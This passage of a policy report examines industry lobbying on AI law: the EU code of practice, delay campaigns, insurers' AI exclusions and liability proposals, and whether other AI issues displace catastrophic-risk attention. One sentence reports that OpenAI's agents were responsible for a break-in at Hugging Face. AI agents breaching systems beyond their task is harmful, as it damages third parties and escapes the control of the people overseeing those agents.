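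Developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Big Tech had "structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. For example, model providers got their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, the campaigners quote a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

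Incumbent industries mostly tried to keep the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from applying to them. In February 2025, the European Tech Alliance, which represents European internet companies, asked for the code to apply only to providers of general-purpose models, Agence Europe reported. This would have exempted companies that only use such models and left frontier developers' duties unchanged. *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the German internet industry association eco, called for practical and legally sound rules.

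Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the final code, but as model developers. The Italian telecom operator Fastweb also signed, because it has trained an Italian-language model. That model is almost certainly far too small for the safety chapter to apply, so its signature is little evidence of how telecom companies view duties for frontier models.

Publishers objected to the copyright chapter from the start. Kroet (2025) reported that in January 2025 fifteen organisations, including News Media Europe and the Federation of European Publishers, complained to the EU's technology commissioner that the draft contradicted copyright law. In March a broader coalition of publishers, journalists and film and music organisations rejected the third draft, as Fortune (2025) reported.

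The final version of the copyright chapter commits developers to respect machine-readable opt-outs, avoid known piracy sites, not bypass paywalls and give copyright owners a way to complain. But it dropped the third draft's commitment to make enquiries about datasets obtained from others. This is a serious gap for publishers, because a developer can honour every opt-out when it collects data itself and still train on a purchased dataset whose collector ignored them. News Media Europe and its allies said the Commission had largely ignored the people these provisions were meant to protect. The European Publishers Council called the result "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives".

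There is little sign that this dispute weakened the safety chapter. Different working groups drafted the copyright and safety chapters, and publishers made no demands about dangerous capabilities. Members of the European Parliament warned in March 2025 that the third draft had weakened testing for systemic risks, but they blamed pressure from the largest developers. The copyright dispute may have helped delay the code past its May deadline, but so may the US government's formal objection in April, which PYMNTS reported.

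Splitting the code into chapters may have protected the safety commitments. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that the copyright chapter went too far. If the code had been a single document, xAI might well have refused to sign it. Meta refused all three chapters, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### "Stop the clock"

A week before the code appeared, more than 40 European chief executives sent the Commission a letter asking it to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. ASML, Airbus and Mistral were among the signatories, and PYMNTS also lists Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa and Siemens Energy. The pause would have covered the duties for high-risk systems due in August 2026 and the duties for general-purpose models due on 2 August 2025, a month after the letter.

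Mercedes-Benz and Lufthansa had an obvious reason to want more time to comply with high-risk rules, but why they would want to pause the rules for models is less clear. Neither company trains frontier models, and the pause would have delayed the documentation that developers owe to companies like them. PYMNTS reports that the late code was central to their concerns, but it was developers who needed the code to comply.

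Mistral's interests may explain this part of the request. General Catalyst, which has invested in Mistral, led the group of companies behind the letter. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who runs General Catalyst's European business, had also helped initiate the 2023 open letter. ASML wasn't yet a Mistral shareholder, but two months after the group's letter it invested €1.3 billion and became its largest shareholder. These connections make it risky to treat the group's letter as evidence of what companies that only buy AI wanted.

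In July 2025 the chief executives of Siemens and SAP told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that the EU should rewrite its AI rules rather than just delay them. Roland Busch of Siemens said he had not signed the letter because it didn't ask for enough. They complained mainly about overlapping data rules, which affect Siemens's factory software much more than frontier safety duties do.

The industry campaign to delay duties for frontier AI failed. The Commission immediately ruled out a pause, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

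### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The campaign for more time on the high-risk rules continued in October 2025, when telecom operators used *Connect Europe and the GSMA views on the Digital Omnibus* to ask for a one-year delay, partly because technical standards were late. (Connect Europe is the new name of ETNO.) They also wanted a narrower definition of "safety component", which determines whether AI in a phone network counts as high-risk. Their definition would exclude components that only prevent indirect damage, non-physical harm or damage caused by third parties, as well as AI used only for cybersecurity.

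These requests concern the operators' own costs. Their paper mentions general-purpose AI only when it asks for clearer definitions of biometric and emotion-reading tools. It doesn't ask for lighter duties on model developers or for more information from them, although an operator with a customer-service agent would benefit from that information.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, in November 2025. The part on AI has been in force since 27 July 2026.

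| Duties | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

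Operators with AI in critical infrastructure therefore got a 16-month extension, four months more than they had requested. *Position Paper On the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026), from the German internet industry association eco, called the proposed extensions positive but insufficient.

The core duties for general-purpose models did not change. The Commission's proposal did include two related changes, neither of which reduces the duties on frontier models. One gave existing generative systems more time to mark their output as AI-generated. The other moved supervision of some products to the AI Office when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model.

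Industry got the part of the stop-the-clock request that lowered its own compliance costs, but not the part that would have delayed frontier duties. This could mean that most companies cared mainly about their own costs. The telecom paper supports that reading, but its timing weakens that evidence. The model duties had already applied for two months when the operators wrote it, so there was no start date left to postpone. The Commission would also have found it harder to suspend duties that developers were already following than to delay duties that nobody had yet met.

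The delay may also make it harder for buyers to get information. A bank that had to comply with the high-risk rules in August 2026 could have told its model supplier that it would have to drop the product without better documentation by then. The deadline is now December 2027, which weakens that threat, and in the meantime the bank depends on the minimum information that the Act requires developers to provide.

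## Insurers: exclusions, liability and extreme losses

A bank that can't inspect the model it buys can try to pass the risk to an insurer, but the insurer usually knows even less about the model. Insurers sell cover for losses that AI causes and lobby on the liability law that determines who pays. They also use AI to set prices and handle claims, and their lobbying on AI law has had the clearest results in this area.

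### Insurers as users of AI

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the first broad state law on AI. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helps make important decisions about people. The bill as introduced would have put insurers under the authority of the attorney general as well as the state's Division of Insurance, which already supervised their algorithms under a 2021 law.

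On 4 May 2024 the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) asked a House committee to amend Colorado's SB24-205. About half an hour later the committee adopted a carve-out without objection, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024). The General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* deems an insurer "in full compliance" with the AI law if it is subject to the 2021 law and any rules under it. The carve-out also covers developers whose AI systems such an insurer uses.

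The amendment was drafted before the hearing, so the lobbying that mattered probably happened earlier. In *Less Drama, More Substance*, Snow and Furman (2024) credit their own law firm, Hall & Evans, and other insurance lobbyists for the change. Lobbyists like to claim victories, but this claim is more believable than most because the original bill, the industry's objection and the new wording are all consistent with it.

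Colorado replaced the law before its main duties took effect. The new one, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027, National Law Review reports. It covers decisions about insurance pricing and claims but again makes special arrangements for insurers, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

Insurers had less success in Brussels. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left insurance off the list of high-risk uses. Governments in the Council then added it in broad terms that included premiums, underwriting and claims. Insurance Europe, the industry's association, objected that insurers already had their own regulators and that nobody had studied the effects. The final Act counts AI as high-risk when insurers use it to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not count car insurance, home insurance or claims handling as high-risk. This was at most a partial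 win for insurers, since governments may have narrowed the category because losing life or health cover hurts people most, not because of the industry's objections. Insurers now have until December 2027 to comply.

Both disputes were about discrimination and duplicate supervision, and neither changed a frontier duty.

### How an AI exclusion works

In a liability policy, the insurer makes a broad promise to pay for certain losses, then lists exclusions. Most American businesses buy commercial general liability cover, which pays when they injure somebody, damage property or commit certain wrongs such as libel. Older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an AI-related loss that otherwise fits the promise. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

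Verisk, a company whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims.
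- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work.

Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I", the independent insurance agents' association.

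Suppose a furniture maker uses a chatbot to write assembly instructions, and a shelf built from them falls on a customer. The insurer could refuse to pay if the policy included CG 40 47, because the injury arose out of generative AI, but would still have to pay if it included only CG 40 48. If the chatbot had instead written an advertisement that libelled a rival, either form would exclude the claim. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so the link between the AI and the injury may not need to be close.

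The insurer W. R. Berkley has a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could leave a defendant without cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

### Permission to exclude

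By late 2025, AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have since filed requests, and that state commissioners have approved over 80% of them.

A filing lets an insurer exclude AI, but some insurers may never do so. AIG has said it has no current plans to. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the three forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November, but there is still no good figure for how many businesses have lost cover.

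Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting more exclusions, this time for AI agents. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, disclosed a break-in that month, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. CSIS presents the exclusions as the market's reaction to the break-in, but they can't have been a reaction to the news, which came out later.

Insurance brokers are less keen on exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers are paid to find cover for clients, so Doyle has a commercial reason to say this. Lam defends exclusions by arguing that without them some insurers would refuse to cover a business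 at all.

### The new AI policies

A small market has grown up to sell what the exclusions take away.

| Policy | Launched | Highest limit per customer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | None identified | AI that performs worse than an agreed, measurable standard |
| AXA XL cyber add-on | October 2024 | None identified | Tampered training data, some infringement claims and breaches of the EU AI Act, but not for users of outside services like ChatGPT |
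| Armilla | April 2025 | $25 million | False output, poor performance and some regulatory violations |
| AIUC | July 2025 | $50 million | Failures of AI agents that pass an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| Coalition deepfake add-on | December 2025 | None identified | The cost of responding to a deepfake, though not necessarily money sent to a fraudster |
| Testudo | January 2026 | None identified | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI |

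*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the combinations where a position could be identified, 53% were advertised cover, 28% were silent and 20% were exclusions. Exclusions are much more common in a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which marks 90 of 112 combinations of risk and policy as excluded. That table, adapted from earlier work by the broker Aon, covers conventional kinds of insurance, while Leung and colleagues include specialist policies and accept sellers' marketing claims. They call their figure for advertised cover an upper bound.

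Insurance limits of $25–50 million are reasonable for claims over a faulty chatbot but far below the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's law. Frontier developers can't buy much more cover. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

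Developers also shift losses onto their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. An insurer that pays a customer's loss normally takes over the customer's right to sue whoever caused it. If the customer paid OpenAI $200,000 last year and lost $5 million, the insurer would probably recover no more than $200,000 from OpenAI.

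### One model failure, 10,000 claims

Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 businesses. Each business has a 1% chance of an AI failure each year that uses up the full amount, so the insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million.

If the failures are independent, the total stays close to the expected 100 claims. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims, and claims would exceed about 127 in only one year in 200.

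Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model and that the only danger is a defect that hits them all at once, which also has a 1% chance of happening each year. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

EU law requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Investors have to provide whatever premiums don't, and in this example they want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk.

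| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost the insurer must be able to survive | $127 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed from investors | $27 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly premium per business | About $10,200 | About $89,200 |

The $89,200 premium is the $10,000 average loss plus each customer's $79,200 share of the 8%. It leaves out running costs, and would be slightly lower if the extra premium counted towards the reserve. Few businesses would pay that much to insure against an average loss of $10,000, even though everybody agrees on the risk.

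Growing to 40,000 customers doesn't help either if one failure affects them all, because the insurer still needs $990,000 of capital per customer. When failures are independent, that growth cuts the capital needed per customer from $2,700 to about $1,300.

The one-in-200 rule can also miss very rare disasters. If the shared failure had a 0.4% chance of happening each year, or one in 250, the rule taken literally would require no capital for it. An insurer could then sell cheap cover, look sound to its regulator, and go bankrupt when the model failed. So a low premium for a very rare disaster may only mean that the insurer never expects to pay claims in full.

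Insurers protect themselves with low limits and exclusions, and by passing some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. But a reinsurer could also face many claims at once if its clients' customers all depend on the same few models. None of the products that Leung and colleagues studied covers this combined loss across insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by AIUC, describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe event causes about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells the kind of policy that such a scenario makes attractive to buyers.

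### Liability law in Europe and America

Liability insurance matters only if someone can be made to pay for harm. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm from AI. These people normally have to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is hard without access to the system. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

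The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it on 16 July. There is no good evidence that insurers caused this. Their interests were mixed, because making it easier to sue would have increased both payouts on existing policies and demand for new ones.

The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require claimants to prove fault. But it mainly helps individuals who suffer injury, property damage or lost data, so a business bankrupted by a faulty model would have to seek compensation another way.

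American insurers have a much clearer agenda, which predates generative AI. They want to limit large jury awards and restrict outside investors who finance lawsuits. In June 2025 they backed a tax on those investors' profits in the same budget bill as the AI moratorium, but Senate rules kept the tax out.

In Colorado, plaintiffs' lawyers proposed ballot measures to abolish the state's caps on damages for things like pain and grief, and opponents proposed one to limit lawyers' fees. The two sides compromised by agreeing to withdraw their measures, and legislators instead raised the caps, including the one for a wrongful death, which rose from $679,990 to $2.125 million. Snow and Furman name APCIA and their own firm among the main negotiators.

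These caps could apply to an AI developer as they do to anyone else. If a model's failure killed 50 people in Colorado, the developer could now owe up to about $106 million for the families' grief, up from $34 million, plus damages for lost earnings. Insurers therefore accepted higher liability to avoid unlimited liability, which fits the earlier prediction that they want a cap. But the deal wasn't about AI, so it shows only what insurers want from liability law in general.

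Verisk's January 2026 package also included an optional exclusion for punitive damages, which courts award to punish rather than compensate (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). This could matter for catastrophic risk because the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for AI developers after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, so that they pay for risks too large to compensate afterwards. A developer whose policy had this exclusion would pay those damages itself.

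### Compulsory cover and the nuclear model

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. The usual model is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now works in layers:

1. Each operator buys $500 million of private insurance per site.
2. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion.
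3. Beyond that, the act limits the operators' liability, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches a version for AI with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, a $100 billion disaster would exceed the combined cover by $79.5 billion, which would fall on the government or the victims. Shifting that loss to them would be a large subsidy if developers paid nothing for it, and it would weaken developers' reason to prevent the worst accidents.

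CSIS supports a federal backstop but doubts that the nuclear model transfers well to AI. The US has roughly a hundred reactors at known sites, and an accident happens at a single site, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies. This objection is strong against a scheme that covers those companies' business losses, but weaker against one that covers only developers' liability for mass-casualty accidents, because there are fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators.

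Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a narrower scheme in which a few major developers would have to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They couldn't rely on a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout works for AIUC, which might benefit from such a market, although the research had other funding.

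### Can insurers act as private regulators?

An insurer that could lose billions has a reason to inspect its customers, demand safeguards and charge reckless ones more. It can also change its requirements faster than a legislature can change the law. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes still shape building law. Car insurers have funded a research body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, since 1959, and manufacturers have long designed cars with its crash tests in mind.

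Insurance can also make a company less careful, because a company that won't pay for its accidents has less reason to avoid them. Trout argues that insurers are most likely to reduce harm overall when the company was already taking too little care. That can happen if a disaster would cost far more than the company owns, or if competition rewards speed. Both could apply to frontier AI.

Say a developer owns $10 billion in assets and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. A safety programme costing $40 million a year would halve that chance. It would save society $50 million a year on average, but the developer only $5 million, because the developer can't lose more than it owns. So the developer doesn't buy it. If the law made the developer insure the full $100 billion, and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the programme would cut the premium by $50 million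 a year and pay for itself. With $300 million of cover, about what OpenAI reportedly had in 2025, the premium would fall by only $150,000 a year.

An insurer can provide $100 billion of cover only if it can pay out $100 billion. Insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay it. It could help prevent extinction only indirectly, if the checks that insurers demand for smaller disasters also make extinction less likely.

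Insurers also lack data. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market and found that most answers reflected opinions, because insurers know little about how customers use AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. Even a good record of deepfakes and copyright suits would do little to help insurers price the risk of a bioweapon. Insurers did begin covering nuclear plants in 1957 with almost no accidents to learn from, but they could rely on engineers' analyses of how a reactor might fail. Nobody can yet analyse a frontier model nearly as well.

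Exclusions are a more immediate problem. An insurer that has excluded AI losses has no financial reason to check its customers' AI. AIUC instead sells cover to companies that pass its audit, then has outside evaluators retest their agents every quarter. According to Fortune (2025), its founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, which evaluates frontier models. But AIUC mostly insures companies whose agents might make expensive mistakes, and auditing those agents is very different from checking whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control.

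Cyber insurance followed a similar path over about 20 years, as insurers excluded cyber risks from standard policies and then sold separate coverage for them. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurance had largely failed as regulation. Insurers competed on price, rarely enforced their security requirements, and paid ransoms that may have financed more attacks. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many did start to require basic protections, such as a second login step. Learning from losses in this way depends on a risk producing thousands of small ones, so it doesn't work when the first loss could be a catastrophe.

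Nuclear insurance is a more encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer made membership a condition of cover. Each operator had reason to want strict inspections, because it shared the cost of the others' accidents. But a federal regulator could also shut plants down, so it's hard to tell how much of the later improvement in safety was due to insurance.

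Insurers can also reduce harm by lobbying for stricter rules on their customers, but there is little sign of this in frontier AI. Staff from the insurers QBE and Generali helped write *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which recommends a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents. The large American and European insurance associations have put their visible effort into rules on insurers' own AI and into lawsuits in general. Insurers also do not always welcome compulsory cover. In 2024 Snow and Furman's firm lobbied against a Colorado bill that would have required gun owners to buy liability insurance and insurers to offer it.

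## Whether one AI issue displaces another

Insurers' lobbying over claims handling and jury awards does not change the legal duties of frontier AI developers, but it could still do harm if it takes up time that legislators would otherwise have spent on catastrophic risk. The same concern applies to copyright, chips, broadband and jobs. The evidence is thin because hardly anyone has measured how legislators divide their attention among AI issues.

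### What the claim requires

Another AI issue crowds out catastrophic risk only if catastrophic risk would otherwise have received more attention, and a falling share of attention doesn't establish that. Suppose a committee holds 10 days of AI hearings one year, four of them on catastrophic risk. The next year, during a dispute over copyright, it holds 30 days, six of them on catastrophic risk. The share spent on catastrophic risk has halved, though the time has risen by half. The dispute displaced four days if the committee would otherwise have spent 10 days on catastrophic risk that year, but it added two if the committee would otherwise have spent only four.

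*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes nearly the opposite view, that people should generally assume claims that one AI issue distracts from another are false. Legislative staff who learn about AI for one issue may later take up another.

Two issues that compete for hearing time can still add votes to the same side when a bill reaches the floor. Opponents of the 2025 AI moratorium mostly cared about separate issues, but that didn't matter because they all wanted the same vote.

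*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the reverse claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It examines whether each supposed effect happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it drew effort away from present harms. Its simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. ChatGPT plausibly also caused both the publishers' lawsuits and the rush for chips. So if attention to copyright and to catastrophic risk both rose after 2022, neither necessarily affected the other.

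### Seventeen interviews about capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) is the best-known interview study of industry influence on American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy, could add to it, and said which mattered most at the time.

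| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Social or technical status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

The list may have prompted some answers, since "agenda-setting" is broad enough to fit many complaints. The low count for information overload is more interesting because Wagner's theory emphasises that channel. The one person who raised it cited the many industry comments on NIST's risk framework.

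In several of the examples of agenda-setting, developers seem to have deliberately tried to displace one issue with another. Interviewees said companies steered officials' attention towards text and image generation and away from military or police uses, and pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. If that worked, an increase in rules for hospitals or employers could partly reflect frontier developers' lobbying, even where an outside industry appeared to be responsible.

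Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think American AI policy was already captured by industry. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that keep out competitors. The researchers defined industry broadly enough to include cloud and hardware companies, but interviewees mainly discussed AI developers, companies that deploy AI, and trade associations. The study barely covers publishers, insurers or telecom operators as such.

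Later research hasn't filled this gap. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in news articles published around large global AI events, but they again studied the companies that develop and deploy large-scale AI. They found 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Tran and colleagues included businesses of every kind but didn't separate the industries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that media companies, the healthcare industry, lawyers and other established groups could also try to sway an AI regulator, because AI threatens their income. This prediction is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure whether it holds.

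### Do extinction headlines distract people?

Experiments on distraction have mostly tested the reverse of crowding out. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

- 3,000 Americans in February 2024;
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024;
- 4,800 Americans in June 2024.

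Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Real headlines were rewritten with ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was, and how much it would matter.

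The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected their results for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
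| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42, which did not appear when the study was repeated. The published figures for the repeat imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely. People also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

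This is good evidence that alarming news about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures, because participants could rate every harm as very serious, while a committee with limited time has to choose which issues to take up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise observes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

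Crowding out, as used here, would mean that headlines about immediate harms reduce concern about catastrophe. The experiments included a group that could be used to test this, but the article's main analysis concerns the extinction headlines. The data are public, so someone could run the other comparison fairly easily.

Another survey gives some support to the idea that concern about one AI issue spreads to others. In December 2025, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first, and this preference was about equally strong in all three areas. People seem to apply a general attitude to AI rather than a separate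 one to each use, though none of the questions was about losing control of a frontier model.

Whether concern about one AI issue spreads to others matters to campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI more than extinction does. A safety group that follows this advice will spend its time talking about chatbots and layoffs. This will bring it closer to winning a duty on frontier AI developers only if the people it persuades come to support that duty too. If they don't, the group will have helped to displace its own issue.

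### Counting laws and hearings

State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) has the most useful breakdown by topic.

| State laws enacted | All of 2025 | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws in total | 159 | 109 |
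| Data-centre laws (counted separately) | 37 | 28 |
| Companion-chatbot laws | 2 | 14 |
| Laws with a full set of frontier duties | 2 | 0, with Illinois's bill passed but not yet law |

The number of state laws on catastrophic risk rose from almost none to a few while attention to AI in general grew enormously. It then stayed roughly level in the first half of 2026, as chatbot bills increased sharply. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, far more than in any other category. These figures are consistent with chatbots and frontier models competing for the same legislators' time.

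Federal opposition could also have produced much the same pattern by holding back frontier bills and leaving chatbot bills alone. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws proposed exceptions for child safety and data centres. Brennen suggests that this may have encouraged legislators to work on those subjects, though both would probably have attracted attention anyway. The number of states with a new AI law by 1 July fell from 39 to 29. In Utah, a frontier bill died after the White House intervened, which is direct evidence of federal opposition, and there is no evidence that attention to chatbots caused the bill to fail.

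The number of laws is also a poor measure of progress on frontier safety. A chatbot law in Oregon mainly protects people in Oregon, but California's SB 53 already covers nearly every large American developer. Engine reports that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill and described such laws as "reverse federalism", in which a few big states set the national standard. Other states may then decline to pass a frontier law because it would add little, not because other AI issues took up their legislators' time.

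Near-term harms also have an advantage that doesn't depend on lobbying. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding evidence favours harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They quote an open letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed California's SB 1047, objecting that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Unlike a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, near-term harms have witnesses who can testify in person, such as parents whose child came to harm after using a chatbot.

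The federal figures are less informative because they don't show what witnesses talked about. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 102 witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry supplied 37% of them, more than any other group.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage overall, though right-leaning American outlets focused most on malicious use. The results combine the whole period, so they don't show whether catastrophic risk's share of coverage rose or fell. The study also excluded paywalled articles, probably including many from the newspapers most active on copyright.

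### When hearings change the subject

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The first three covered general rules, and at one of them Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned about severe risks. The fourth covered journalism and the fifth covered election deepfakes. The last heard from former insiders from AI companies, some of whom discussed the dangers of more advanced systems. The subcommittee thus spent one hearing on publishers' concerns and later returned to frontier AI. Its leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, later introduced the federal testing bill of September 2025.

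The clearest example of one subject leading to another is a House hearing on competition with China on 25 June 2025. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" (U.S. Congress, 2025). *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes an observer who called the hearing the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) in Congress's history.

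By contrast, *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* found almost no mention of catastrophic risk at a Senate hearing on winning the AI race seven weeks earlier. The difference may be due more to the witnesses than to the subject. The Senate heard from the heads of OpenAI, AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and from Microsoft's president. The House panel included an Anthropic co-founder and the head of a group that campaigns on the risks of superhuman AI. This is a guess based on only two hearings, but it suggests that an industry could affect the agenda more by supplying witnesses than by choosing the topic.

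### Drowned out, then back

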